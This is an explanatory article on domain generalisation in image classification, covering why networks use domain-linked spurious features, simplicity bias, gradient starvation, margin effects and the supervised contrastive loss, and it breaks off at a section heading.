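# Domain generalisation with contrastive learning: why classifiers confuse domain with class, and what pairwise losses do about it

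## The task: learn from several domains, predict in one never seen

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a classifier on data from several sources so that it also works on a source that supplied no training data. For example, a group with labelled X-rays from four hospitals may want a model that works in a fifth. Researchers call each source a domain. Classifiers often do worse on a new domain than on familiar ones, and a common reason is that they have learned features that identify the source but have little to do with the class. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) lists failures of this sort, including driving systems that struggle in unfamiliar light or weather, medical models that fail at another health centre, and networks that rely on texture or on the background behind an object.

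Contrastive learning offers one family of remedies. A contrastive loss trains the network to place some pairs of examples close together and others far apart. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design in domain generalisation, which adds such a loss to the ordinary classification loss. The added loss is meant to place a sketched dog near a photographed dog and away from a sketched horse. Whether that helps depends a good deal on how the domains differ and how one measures success.

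### Domains and the objective

A domain is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. Write $x$ for an input, say an image, and $y$ for its class; domain $d$ is then a distribution $P^d(X,Y)$, and no two domains share the same one. Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla (2023), in *Domain Generalization for Domain-Linked Classes*, define the term this way. The source domains, numbered $1$ to $M$, supply labelled training examples. The target domain $T$ supplies none and serves only for testing. The goal, which Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) write in much the same form in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, is a predictor $F$ with the smallest expected loss on the target:

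$$\min_{F}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^{T}}\big[\ell(F(x),y)\big],$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. A stricter version, in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), replaces the single target with the worst case over every domain that could occur, of which the sources are a finite subset.

The learner cannot evaluate either objective during training, because both involve distributions from which it has no sample. It needs an assumption about how the target relates to the sources. *Rural Readiness* (2026) shows why by considering all the classifiers whose error stays below some threshold on every source domain. Without such an assumption, any of them might fail on the target, so source data alone support no better guarantee than the target error of the worst classifier in the set. Every method in the field therefore relies on a guess about what stays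 the same across domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call these guesses untestable, and they add that ordinary supervised learning also relies on one, namely that training and test data come from the same distribution.

Domain generalisation is easily confused with domain adaptation, in which the learner also gets unlabelled examples from the target domain, such as X-rays from the fifth hospital without the diagnoses. One can then measure how the new images differ from the old ones and adjust the model to suit. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) specifies that in domain generalisation no examples from the target domain are available, labelled or unlabelled. The learner can find out how domains vary only by comparing the source domains, and there are often just three of them.

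### Encoder, classifier and plain training

Most methods split the predictor $F$ into two parts. An encoder $f$ turns the input $x$ into a vector $h=f(x)$, called the representation, and a classifier $g$ turns $h$ into a prediction, so that $F(x)=g(f(x))$. The classifier's only input is $h$, so if the encoder discards the style of a picture, the classifier cannot use it. Much of the field's work therefore tries to make the encoder discard the right information.

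The baseline is empirical risk minimisation, usually shortened to ERM and here called plain training. It pools the source examples, ignores which domain each one came from, and minimises the average classification loss:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d}\ell\big(g(f(x_i^d)),\,y_i^d\big),$$

with $N_d$ examples in domain $d$ and $N$ in all. Li and colleagues average within each domain first and then across domains, which gives a small domain as much weight as a large one. Both versions lack any term that asks the representation to look alike across domains. Plain training is nonetheless hard to beat: in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison none of eight purpose-built methods improved on its average accuracy by more than one point.

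### The standard image benchmarks

Five image collections appear in nearly all of this literature. The counts below are for the versions in DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite.

| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photos, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 7 (dog, guitar, house and so on) | 9,991 |
| VLCS | four photo collections: VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101, SUN09 | 5 (bird, car, chair, dog, person) | 10,729 |
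| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product pictures without a background, real-world photos | 65 everyday objects | 15,588 |
| TerraIncognita | wildlife photos from camera traps at four locations | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 345 | 586,575 |

"Domain" means different things in different benchmarks. In VLCS, every image is a photograph, and the domains reflect the habits of the people who assembled each collection. In TerraIncognita, the domains differ in camera location. Li and colleagues created PACS because they thought photo-only benchmarks were too easy. When they plotted the features of a pretrained network, the VLCS domains largely overlapped, but the PACS domains separated. They also argued that sketches, or paintings in a particular style, give a better reason for the task, because there may be too few to train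 on, whereas one can always collect more photographs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were less persuaded. They pointed out that anyone who needed to classify cartoons would find it easiest to label a few, and they suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

### Hiding one domain, and the trouble with tuning

The standard test hides one domain, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the hidden one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the typical case of training on the photos, paintings and cartoons of PACS, then testing on the sketches. Researchers repeat this with each domain in turn as the target and report the average, which can hide large differences between domains. In DomainBed, plain training reached 97.8% accuracy on PACS when the hidden domain was photos and 77.9% when it was cartoons. Photos are also less "unseen" than the other domains,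 because the encoder had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Choosing hyperparameters is more awkward. These are settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate or the weight on an added contrastive loss. In ordinary supervised learning, one tries several values and keeps whichever does best on held-out data from the test distribution. In domain generalisation, that data would come from the target domain, which the learner may not use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three ways of choosing.

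- Source validation sets aside part of each source domain, pools these parts and picks the model that does best on them. It assumes that the target resembles the sources.
- Leave-one-source-out validation hides each source domain in turn, trains on the rest, and picks the setting with the best average on the hidden sources. It assumes that all the domains, target included, are draws from some common population of domains, and it needs one training run per source for every setting tried.
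- Oracle selection picks the model that does best on held-out target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept it as a valid benchmark procedure, though they report it, with the number of looks at the target limited to twenty per method.

Source validation can fail badly when a feature predicts the class only in the sources. In Colored MNIST, a two-class set of handwritten digits, colour correlates with the label in one direction in two domains and in the opposite direction in the third. When the third was the target, plain training scored 10.0% under source validation, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that seeks a representation for which the same classifier is best in every source, scored 10.1%. With oracle selection, the same two methods reached 30.0% and 65.2%. Source validation had favoured models that relied on colour, because colour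 predicted the label in the sources. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) used oracle selection on its version of Colored MNIST for this reason.

The oracle makes less difference on more ordinary data, but across DomainBed as a whole it still added about two points of accuracy, roughly twice the largest gain that any method showed over plain training. Papers that tune differently are therefore hard to compare, and practice still varies. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) relies on the oracle. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activity from sensor readings, mainly uses source validation but also reports oracle results, with a warning that the oracle leaks information about the target.

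Leave-one-source-out validation has helped little, even though it mimics the actual task. In DomainBed it did worse than source validation on several datasets. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tried a more careful rule that shortlists the 16 best of 64 settings by source validation, then picks the one with the best leave-one-source-out score after a penalty for uneven results across sources. Zaveri developed the rule on VLCS and OfficeHome, then tested it unchanged on TerraIncognita and on SVIRO, a benchmark with ten domains. It gained 0.097 percentage points over source validation alone, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960, so it could be modestly helpful or modestly harmful. It did worse on nine of the fourteen targets. Results on single targets ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3, which suggests that differences among the sources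 are a weak guide to how a new domain will differ from them.

### Two ways in which domains can differ

Domains may differ only in how their inputs look. If dogs and every other class make up the same share of the sketches as of the photos, knowing that a picture is a sketch doesn't help in guessing what it shows. But class frequencies may differ as well. If most of the sketches but few of the photos show horses, knowing the domain helps in guessing the class. This is called domain-class correlation.

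Cao, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*, write the two differences between domains $i$ and $j$ as $P^i(X)\neq P^j(X)$ and $P^i(Y)\neq P^j(Y)$. They observe that most existing methods address the first and assume equal class frequencies. Real datasets often violate that assumption. In their example, pneumonia is more common in one hospital and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in another. Any feature that identifies the hospital, such as the look of its scanner's images, then carries information about the diagnosis.

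Both descriptions concern the sources. How much harm follows depends on the target, and for that comparison Ye and colleagues introduced a pair of measures. They begin from features that determine the label and relate to it identically in training and test data; these are stable features. The other features, written $s$ below, cause the trouble. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution. Diversity shift comes from values of $s$ that occur in only one of the two:

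$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\text{unshared } s}|p(s)-q(s)|\,ds.$$

Correlation shift comes from values that occur in both but go with different labels:

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\text{shared } s}\sqrt{p(s)\,q(s)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid s)-q(y\mid s)|\,ds.$$

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1, and the square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either the sources or the target. A spurious feature predicts the class in the sources but not reliably elsewhere, and correlation shift measures how far such predictions fail on the target. Ye and colleagues estimate the two shifts on real data by training a network to tell training examples from test examples, then comparing the distributions of the features it learns. The estimated correlation shift was zero on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita.

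Unequal class frequencies correspond only loosely to correlation shift. They create domain-class correlation, which describes the source domains individually, whereas correlation shift is a difference between all the training data and the test data. Ye and colleagues assume that each class is equally common in the training and test data, and reweight the examples where it is not. Domain-class correlation makes correlation shift possible because it relates the features that identify a domain to the class, and this relation may not hold in the target domain.

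### A running example

A toy case small enough to work by hand helps distinguish these ideas. There are two classes, circles and triangles, and two source domains of equal size. Every item in the first domain is red, and every item in the second is blue. Nine in ten red items are circles, and nine in ten blue items are triangles. Colour is always clear, but the images are poor, so the shape the network extracts is correct only 80% of the time, for both classes and in every domain. Shape is the stable feature and colour is the spurious one. Qin and colleagues build a similar example with images, in which 90% of the zeros are red and 90% of the ones are green.

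Half the pooled items are circles, so the assumption of equal class frequencies holds for any target that is also half circles, even though each source domain is unbalanced. If the target is entirely green, a colour that never occurs in training, diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0. If the target instead has equal numbers of red and blue items but the proportions of shapes within each colour are reversed, so that nine in ten red items are triangles, diversity shift is 0 and correlation shift is 0.8. Correlation shift falls to 0.4 if circles and triangles are equally common within each colour.

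## How a network comes to use the domain as a clue to the class

In the running example, colour (red for circles, blue for triangles) matches the class 90% of the time in the sources, and the extracted shape does so 80% of the time. Colour and extracted shape are independent given the class, because errors in reading the shape are equally common in both domains. Bayes' rule then lets one add up the evidence from the two, measured in log-odds: the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of a circle and the probability of a triangle. Red adds ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and blue subtracts as much. An extracted circle adds ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and an extracted triangle subtracts as much. With $c=1$ for red and $-1$ for blue, and $s=1$ for an extracted circle and $-1$ for an extracted triangle,

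$$\ln\frac{P(\text{circle}\mid c,s)}{P(\text{triangle}\mid c,s)}=2.20\,c+1.39\,s.$$

If a red item looks like a triangle, the total is 0.81, so a circle is still more likely, with a probability of 9/13, or about 69%. Colour outweighs shape whenever the two conflict, so the best predictor on the pooled source data always follows colour, and shape affects only its confidence. This predictor works well until the relation between colour and class changes.

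| Target domain | Best predictor on the sources | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| Colour related to class as in the sources | 90% | 80% |
| Colour unrelated to class | 50% | 80% |
| Relation reversed | 10% | 80% |

A colour that never occurred in training does less harm than a reversal. Suppose that every target item is green. If the network treats green as neither red nor blue, the colour term is zero, the prediction depends on shape, and accuracy is 80%. A real network might respond to green as if it were partly red. Shape still decides every prediction while the colour term is below 1.39, but above that the classifier labels every item a circle. If half the items are circles, accuracy therefore falls no lower than 50%, because a new colour shifts all items by the same amount, whereas a reversed colour shifts nine items in ten towards the wrong class.

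Minimising the average loss on the sources does not discourage this. Fokoué (2026) states the general point as a theorem in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, but the proof assumes that the spurious feature lowers the source loss. It does in the running example, where the lowest average cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is 0.50 with shape alone, 0.33 with colour alone and 0.25 with both.

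### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, designed Colored MNIST so that the same arithmetic applies to images. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, set out the recipe step by step:

1. Give digits 0–4 the preliminary label 0 and digits 5–9 the label 1.
2. Flip a quarter of these labels at random. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
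3. Colour the digit red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colour with probability 0.2 in one source domain, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the target.

The digit therefore predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour predicts it 85% of the time on average in the sources and 10% in the target. Since the colour depends on the final label and not on the digit, the two clues are independent given the label, with log-odds of 1.10 for the digit and 1.73 for colour. For this reason, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) treats the dataset as an instance of the abstract "Two-Bit" problem. Unlike in the running example, colour does not identify the domain here, since both sources contain both colours. The sources differ only in how strongly colour predicts the label, and a method can use that difference to detect that colour is unreliable.

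Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, report 91.1% training accuracy and 23.7% target accuracy for plain training. A network given only greyscale digits scored 73.5% and 73.0%. Colour and digit together cannot account for the 91.1%, so the plainly trained network must also have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. When the researchers removed the digits and kept only the reversed colours, this network scored 9.4%, which is what following colour would give. Its higher target accuracy on the full images shows that the shape of the digit had a small influence. These figures are generous because the researchers tuned every method on the target domain.

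Colour is the better predictor in this dataset, which could explain why networks use it. But colour still affected accuracy when Qin and colleagues trained on a version in which digit and label go together far more closely. Accuracy was above 95% when training and test images had the same colour bias, but it dropped sharply when 90% of the training digits had their class's usual colour and the test images had no bias. If the shape determines the class, colour adds no information and the best predictor ignores it. Networks use it anyway because of how they train.

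### Simple features and starved gradients

Some features are easier to learn than others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. The fewer the pieces, the simpler the feature. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find models that use simple features.

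Their main image experiment joined pictures in pairs, a handwritten 0 with a photo of a car and a handwritten 1 with a photo of a truck. Either half is enough to tell the two classes apart, and a network trained on the photos alone reached 95.4% accuracy. On the joined images, four standard architectures all reached 100%. The researchers then shuffled one half among the test images, so that it no longer matched the class. Shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photos had almost no effect, so the networks were relying almost entirely on the digits. In a separate synthetic test, networks relied on a simple feature that was right 95% of the time, even though more complex features were always right.

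Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, in which the weights on the complex feature hardly move from their random starting values. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a rigorous general definition of the bias for such networks, where earlier work had relied on specially constructed datasets. The idea that spurious features in real data are usually the simple ones is a conjecture, but it is plausible for domains, because a tint or a plain white background is easier to detect than the difference between a dog and a horse across photos and sketches.

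Simplicity accounts for what a network learns first. Why doesn't it learn the other feature later? The answer involves the shape of the cross-entropy loss. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$ and a score $f(x)$, define the margin as $m=y\,f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence. The loss on one example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to

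$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Once colour alone has raised an item's margin to 5, the item contributes about one seventy-fifth as much to the gradient as it did at a margin of 0. The part of the gradient that would have strengthened the network's response to shape shrinks by the same proportion. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) called this gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, where they used the term for frequent features that hold back the learning of rarer ones.

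Pezeshki and colleagues made the idea precise. Let $s_i^2$ measure the strength of feature $i$ in the data, and let $z_j^*$ be the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

that is, if strengthening one feature in the data weakens the final response to the other. They proved that this happens to the weaker of two features in a two-class problem when training couples them. The proof covers very wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in the parameters.

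A small change in the training data can make a network rely on a single feature. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units was trained on points in a plane, arranged so that no straight line could separate the classes. It learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly, opening a narrow gap between the classes along the horizontal axis, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout and a different optimiser did not make it use the vertical coordinate again.

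Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises the squared scores so that no feature can push margins very high. On Colored MNIST, it raised target accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% without using domain labels, though tuning again used the target. The network still learned colour. With the digits removed, it scored 9.4%, the same as the network trained without the penalty, but it was much less confident, so the digit could override colour when both were present.

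### Spurious features in the easiest tasks

These accounts don't cover a simpler case, in which the stable feature always predicts the class correctly and is easy to learn, while the spurious feature is sometimes wrong. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers on such tasks in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. When a linear boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights of all the classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

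That classifier seems safe at first. Suppose a stable feature always equals the label and a colour equals it nine times in ten, both coded as ±1. A weight of 1 on the stable feature gives every example a margin of 1. Any weight on colour would lower the margin of the minority of examples whose colour points to the wrong class. The best weight on colour is therefore zero, however strong the correlation.

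Real stable features are not single numbers, and fitting more examples with them takes larger weights. This creates what Nagarajan and colleagues call a geometric skew. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights that fit every example from stable features alone, and $w_{\text{min}}$ the smallest that fit only the minority. The minority contains few examples, so $w_{\text{min}}$ is much smaller. It is then cheaper to use colour for the majority and stable features for the rest. With $r=\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert/\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ and colour coded as ±1, the weight on colour satisfies

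$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\;w_{\text{colour}}\;\le\;\frac1r-1.$$

If $r=0.04$, for example, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the colour then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into an error. As the correlation weakens, $r$ approaches 1 and the upper limit falls to zero. To test whether deep networks have the same problem, the researchers added a coloured line to photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection. The line's colour correlated with the class only during training. The accuracy of a ResNet, a standard image network, fell by about ten points or more once the correlation changed.

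The other failure occurs even when the maximum-margin classifier makes no use of colour, because training stops long before the network reaches that classifier. In the first steps all examples have similar gradients, so the weight on colour moves in proportion to the majority's share minus the minority's, or 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Later steps undo this slowly because the gradients have shrunk. The influence of colour relative to the stable feature declines only as $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so the influence at a thousand steps is not halved until about a million. To isolate this statistical skew, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of every image, one with a spurious feature that matched the class and one with a feature that did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication leaves the geometry of the data unchanged, yet networks trained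 on the unbalanced set depended more on the spurious feature.

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a more severe failure by adding noise. Their examples had a stable feature equal to the label, a spurious feature ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 coordinates of random noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy on them but scored below 40% on test data with the correlation reversed, even after 50,000 passes through the training set.

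Weight size again explains the result. A margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 if the classifier uses the stable feature, but only 0.1 if it uses the spurious one. Using the spurious feature misclassifies about 100 examples, which the classifier can fit by memorising their noise. Combining the spurious feature with memorisation needs smaller weights overall than relying mainly on the stable feature, but is of little use on new examples. The classifier had fewer weights than training examples, so an oversized model cannot explain the failure.

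Puli and colleagues propose aiming for equal margins instead of large ones. In their linear task, with fewer coordinates than examples, the only classifier that gives every example the same margin uses the stable feature alone. They tested several losses that discourage margins above a threshold, a group in which they include spectral decoupling. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 70.8% to 80.5%. They dispute the original explanation, the starvation theory, because one of its assumptions fails in their linear task, yet spectral decoupling still helps there. Under both explanations, cross-entropy lets margins on easy examples grow needlessly.

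### Large learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Puli and colleagues found that adjusting the learning rate and weight decay changed plain training's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which gender correlates with hair colour. They suggested that large steps make training unstable, which stops margins from growing and so keeps them closer to equal.

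Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) propose a different mechanism in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Early in training, the network predicts mostly from the spurious feature, so it is right on most examples and wrong on those where the feature conflicts with the class, such as red triangles. A large learning rate makes the scores grow fast, so the network soon becomes confidently wrong about these conflicting examples. As the scores grow, the cross-entropy loss rises in proportion to them on wrong predictions and shrinks exponentially on right ones.

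Suppose that colour indicates the wrong class for 2.5% of the examples, and that all scores have the same size. At a size of 1, these conflicting examples account for about 10% of the total loss. At a size of 5, they account for 95%. The effect is the same as giving them more weight in the training set, and the gradient now pushes against the use of colour. With small steps, however, the network can keep using colour and memorise the exceptions.

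In their version of Colored MNIST, the digit determines the class and colour conflicts with it in 2.5% of training images. An 18-layer ResNet's accuracy on test images without the correlation ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% across learning rates from 0.001 to 0.25, and higher rates did better. They also built a ten-class version of the joined digits and photos, in which the photo determines the class and the digit conflicts with it in 10% of training images. Accuracy there ranged from 26.2% to 47.5%, so even the best learning rate left the network wrong on more than half the test images.

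Barsbey and colleagues tested the equal-margins explanation by comparing the average loss on conflicting examples with the average loss on other examples. On two datasets, the two losses were closer at low learning rates, contrary to what that explanation predicts. Accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that came from conflicting examples at any point in training, which supports their own account. They acknowledge that their account is still far from a complete theory.

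For domain generalisation, the mechanism is limited because it needs conflicting examples, and a class that occurs in only one domain has none. It also cannot change which predictor has the lowest source loss, so it offers no obvious help in the running example, where colour is the better clue. If plain training with a poorly chosen learning rate can lose 20 points, a new method may appear to beat plain training when better tuning would have done as well.

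### When domain and class are uncorrelated

Suppose circles and triangles are equally common among red and blue items. The log-odds for colour are ln 1 = 0, so colour does not help predict shape. The representation may still place red circles in one cluster and blue circles in another.

An encoder can record the domain in its representation $h$ without raising the classification loss. If the classifier is linear with weights $W$, the loss depends on $h$ only through the scores $Wh$, so adding a vector $v$ with $Wv=0$ to $h$ leaves the loss unchanged. The encoder can record the domain along such directions, and it will usually do so from the start. Li and colleagues, for instance, found that a pretrained network's features already separated the PACS domains.

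Starvation probably adds to the split. Different features can identify a class in different domains. For example, fur helps to identify a dog in a photo, while a sketch may show only an outline. Once the network classifies dog photos confidently from fur, it learns little about outlines from them. Photographed and sketched dogs may then end up far apart in the representation, even though the network classifies both as dogs.

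Qin and colleagues make a related causal argument that a spurious feature can become linked to the label through the representation itself. Training makes the representation depend on both the features and the label, and two independent causes of the same thing become dependent when that thing is held fixed. Their evidence does not isolate this effect, because colour and label were already correlated in their biased training data.

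A split of this kind does no harm on the source domains, but an unfamiliar domain may move $h$ in a direction that affects the scores. Nagarajan and colleagues have two experiments that come close to testing this. In the first, they trained a ResNet on cat and dog photos, most tinted blue and the rest green, with no relation between tint and animal. When they tested it on green images only, accuracy fell by 20 points or more. They trace this to a less visible correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels. In the second, they drew the same line on every training image and made it brighter at test time, as a faulty camera might. Accuracy fell by 27 points or more. In both cases, the feature that changed had looked harmless by the usual test, which is whether it correlates with the class. The researchers measured accuracy, not the layout of the representation,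 so the link to clusters within a class remains an inference.

### Retraining only the last layer

An experiment by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, suggests that plain training already learns features good enough for new domains, and that the weak point is the final linear classifier rather than the encoder. They find that retraining only that layer with a small amount of target data gives excellent performance. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reach a similar conclusion by keeping the encoder fixed and refitting the last layer on data in which the spurious correlation is absent.

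In the running example, following colour alone gives the same source accuracy as using both clues, but adding shape lowers the loss from 0.33 to 0.25. Reducing the loss therefore favours encoding shape, even though shape never changes a prediction. If the representation contains both colour $c$ and shape $s$, the original classifier computes $2.20\,c+1.39\,s$ and scores 10% on the reversed target. Refitting only the classifier on items whose colour is unrelated to their class changes the weights to 0 and 1.39 and raises accuracy to 80%.

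This can be reconciled with simplicity bias, because Shah and colleagues showed only that the *scores* of their image networks did not depend on the photos. The encoders might still have contained some information about the photos that the last layer did not use. Their theorem is stronger evidence for a deficient encoder, because it concerns the hidden weights, but it covers a small network trained from scratch, whereas encoders in domain generalisation usually start from ImageNet, where they have learned to recognise many objects. However, the quality of the encoder can vary. Barsbey and colleagues found that the learning rate changes the representation as well as the accuracy, and on their Colored MNIST, a measure of how well the classes separate in the representation varied from 0.21 to 0.64.

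Domain generalisation rules out refitting on target data, but source data can sometimes be used instead. In the running example, one can select equal numbers of red circles, red triangles, blue circles and blue triangles. Colour predicts nothing in this subset, so a last layer fitted to it will use shape. Discarding the surplus examples is safer than giving them less weight because, as Puli and colleagues point out, reweighting leads to the same maximum-margin classifier as training without weights. However, a smaller set is easier to overfit. Balancing also works only for features that mark the domain. In Colored MNIST both colours occur in both sources, so balancing domains and classes leaves the correlation between colour and label in place. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead adjust each domain's features separately to bring them into a common space, then fit one linear predictor there.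 On features from fine-tuned networks, this did as well as earlier methods or better.

Changing the encoder is therefore justified only if it does something that a better last layer could not. Removing colour from the representation stops the classifier from using it, but in the running example that yields the same 80% as refitting the last layer. There is more reason to change the encoder when starvation has left the stable feature weak, or when the encoder represents a class so differently in each domain that no single linear layer will work in a new domain. A contrastive loss could help in both cases. Showing that it does would require comparing an encoder trained with that loss to a plainly trained one, with both last layers fitted equally carefully.

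A comparison by Puli and colleagues gives some reason for caution, though it did not include last-layer retraining. They tested Correct-n-Contrast, which first predicts each example's spurious feature and then uses a contrastive loss to bring together examples of the same class whose predicted features differ. On CelebA it raised worst-group accuracy to 81.1%, from 72.8% with plain training, but on Waterbirds it scored 68.0%, below plain training's 70.8%. Spectral decoupling, which only adds a penalty to the classification loss, reached 81.4% on CelebA and 80.5% on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds figure may understate how well Correct-n-Contrast can do, because its original, better result depended on unusually strong weight decay when training the network that predicts the spurious features.

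## The pairwise contrastive loss and what each kind of pair does

A contrastive loss compares pairs of examples, such as a photo of a dog and a sketch of one, whereas a classification loss scores each example separately. Many domain generalisation methods start from the supervised contrastive loss, which Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* for ordinary image classification, where the data isn't divided into domains.

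### The loss, symbol by symbol

Training uses one batch of examples at a time. For each example $x_i$ in the batch, the encoder produces the representation $h_i=f(x_i)$. A small extra network called the projection head, written $\pi$, turns $h_i$ into a shorter vector, which is then divided by its own length:

$$z_i=\frac{\pi(h_i)}{\lVert\pi(h_i)\rVert}.$$

The similarity of a pair is the dot product $s_{ij}=z_i\cdot z_j$, which equals the cosine of the angle between $z_i$ and $z_j$ because both vectors have length 1. It is 1 if the vectors coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

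Now take one example $i$ as the anchor. Let $A(i)$ be all the other examples in the batch, $P(i)$ the ones with the anchor's class (its positives) and $N(i)$ the ones with a different class (its negatives). With $|P(i)|$ for the number of positives, the anchor's loss is

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\ln\frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{s_{ia}/\tau}},$$

and the loss for the batch is the sum or average over all anchors. The fraction is a softmax: it gives each of the other examples a share, and the shares add up to 1. The loss falls as the positives take larger shares. It never reaches zero when there are several positives, because they have to divide the total between them. The lowest possible value is $\ln|P(i)|$, or 2.20 for nine positives.

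The temperature $\tau$ controls how concentrated the shares are on the nearest examples. At $\tau=0.1$, the value Khosla and colleagues used, an example at similarity 0.9 gets 55 times the share of one at 0.5, compared with 2.2 times at $\tau=0.5$.

Khosla and colleagues put two randomly altered copies of each image into the batch, so one of the anchor's positives is another version of the same image. When they averaged over the positives before taking the logarithm instead of after, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.7% to 67.4%.

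### How the gradient moves an anchor

The logarithm of the fraction splits into two terms, and the second is the same for every positive:

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{\tau|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}s_{ip}+\ln\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{s_{ia}/\tau}.$$

Write $w_{ia}$ for the softmax share of example $a$. Differentiating the first term with respect to $z_i$ gives minus the average of the positives, and differentiating the second gives the average of all the other examples weighted by their shares, both divided by $\tau$. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the anchor moves in the direction

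$$-\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_i}=\frac1\tau\Big[\sum_{p\in P(i)}\Big(\frac{1}{|P(i)|}-w_{ip}\Big)z_p-\sum_{n\in N(i)}w_{in}\,z_n\Big].$$

Each negative pushes the anchor away in proportion to its softmax share. Each positive pulls the anchor closer by the amount its share falls below $1/|P(i)|$. Because the shares add up to 1, the total pull and the total push both equal the combined share of the negatives.

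A positive whose share exceeds $1/|P(i)|$ pushes the anchor away. *Tuned Contrastive Learning* (2023) treats this as a flaw, since positives then act partly as negatives. It also notes that adding positives to the batch reduces the share of a negative close to the anchor, and therefore weakens its push. In domain generalisation, if the anchor is a red circle, the other red circles nearby reduce the share of a red triangle close to it.

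The formula also suggests why the position of the average matters so much. If the average is inside the logarithm, each positive's target changes from $1/|P(i)|$ to its share among the positives alone, so a distant positive has a tiny target and hardly pulls at all. In the standard form, every positive has the same target, however far away it is. This is more useful here because the distant positives are often from other domains.

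Dividing by the length also cancels the part of each pull or push that points along $z_i$, which leaves a force proportional to $\sqrt{1-(z_i\cdot z_a)^2}$. Positives close to the anchor therefore contribute almost nothing, which Khosla and colleagues present as a built-in focus on hard pairs. But the factor is also zero for a positive exactly opposite the anchor and for a negative at the same point as the anchor. If an encoder put all red items at one point and all blue items at the opposite point, the gradient would be zero even though the loss was far above its minimum. Real representations never coincide exactly, and with $\tau=0.1$ and a large batch, the push from a negative is strongest at a similarity of about 0.95.

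### Joining it to the classification loss

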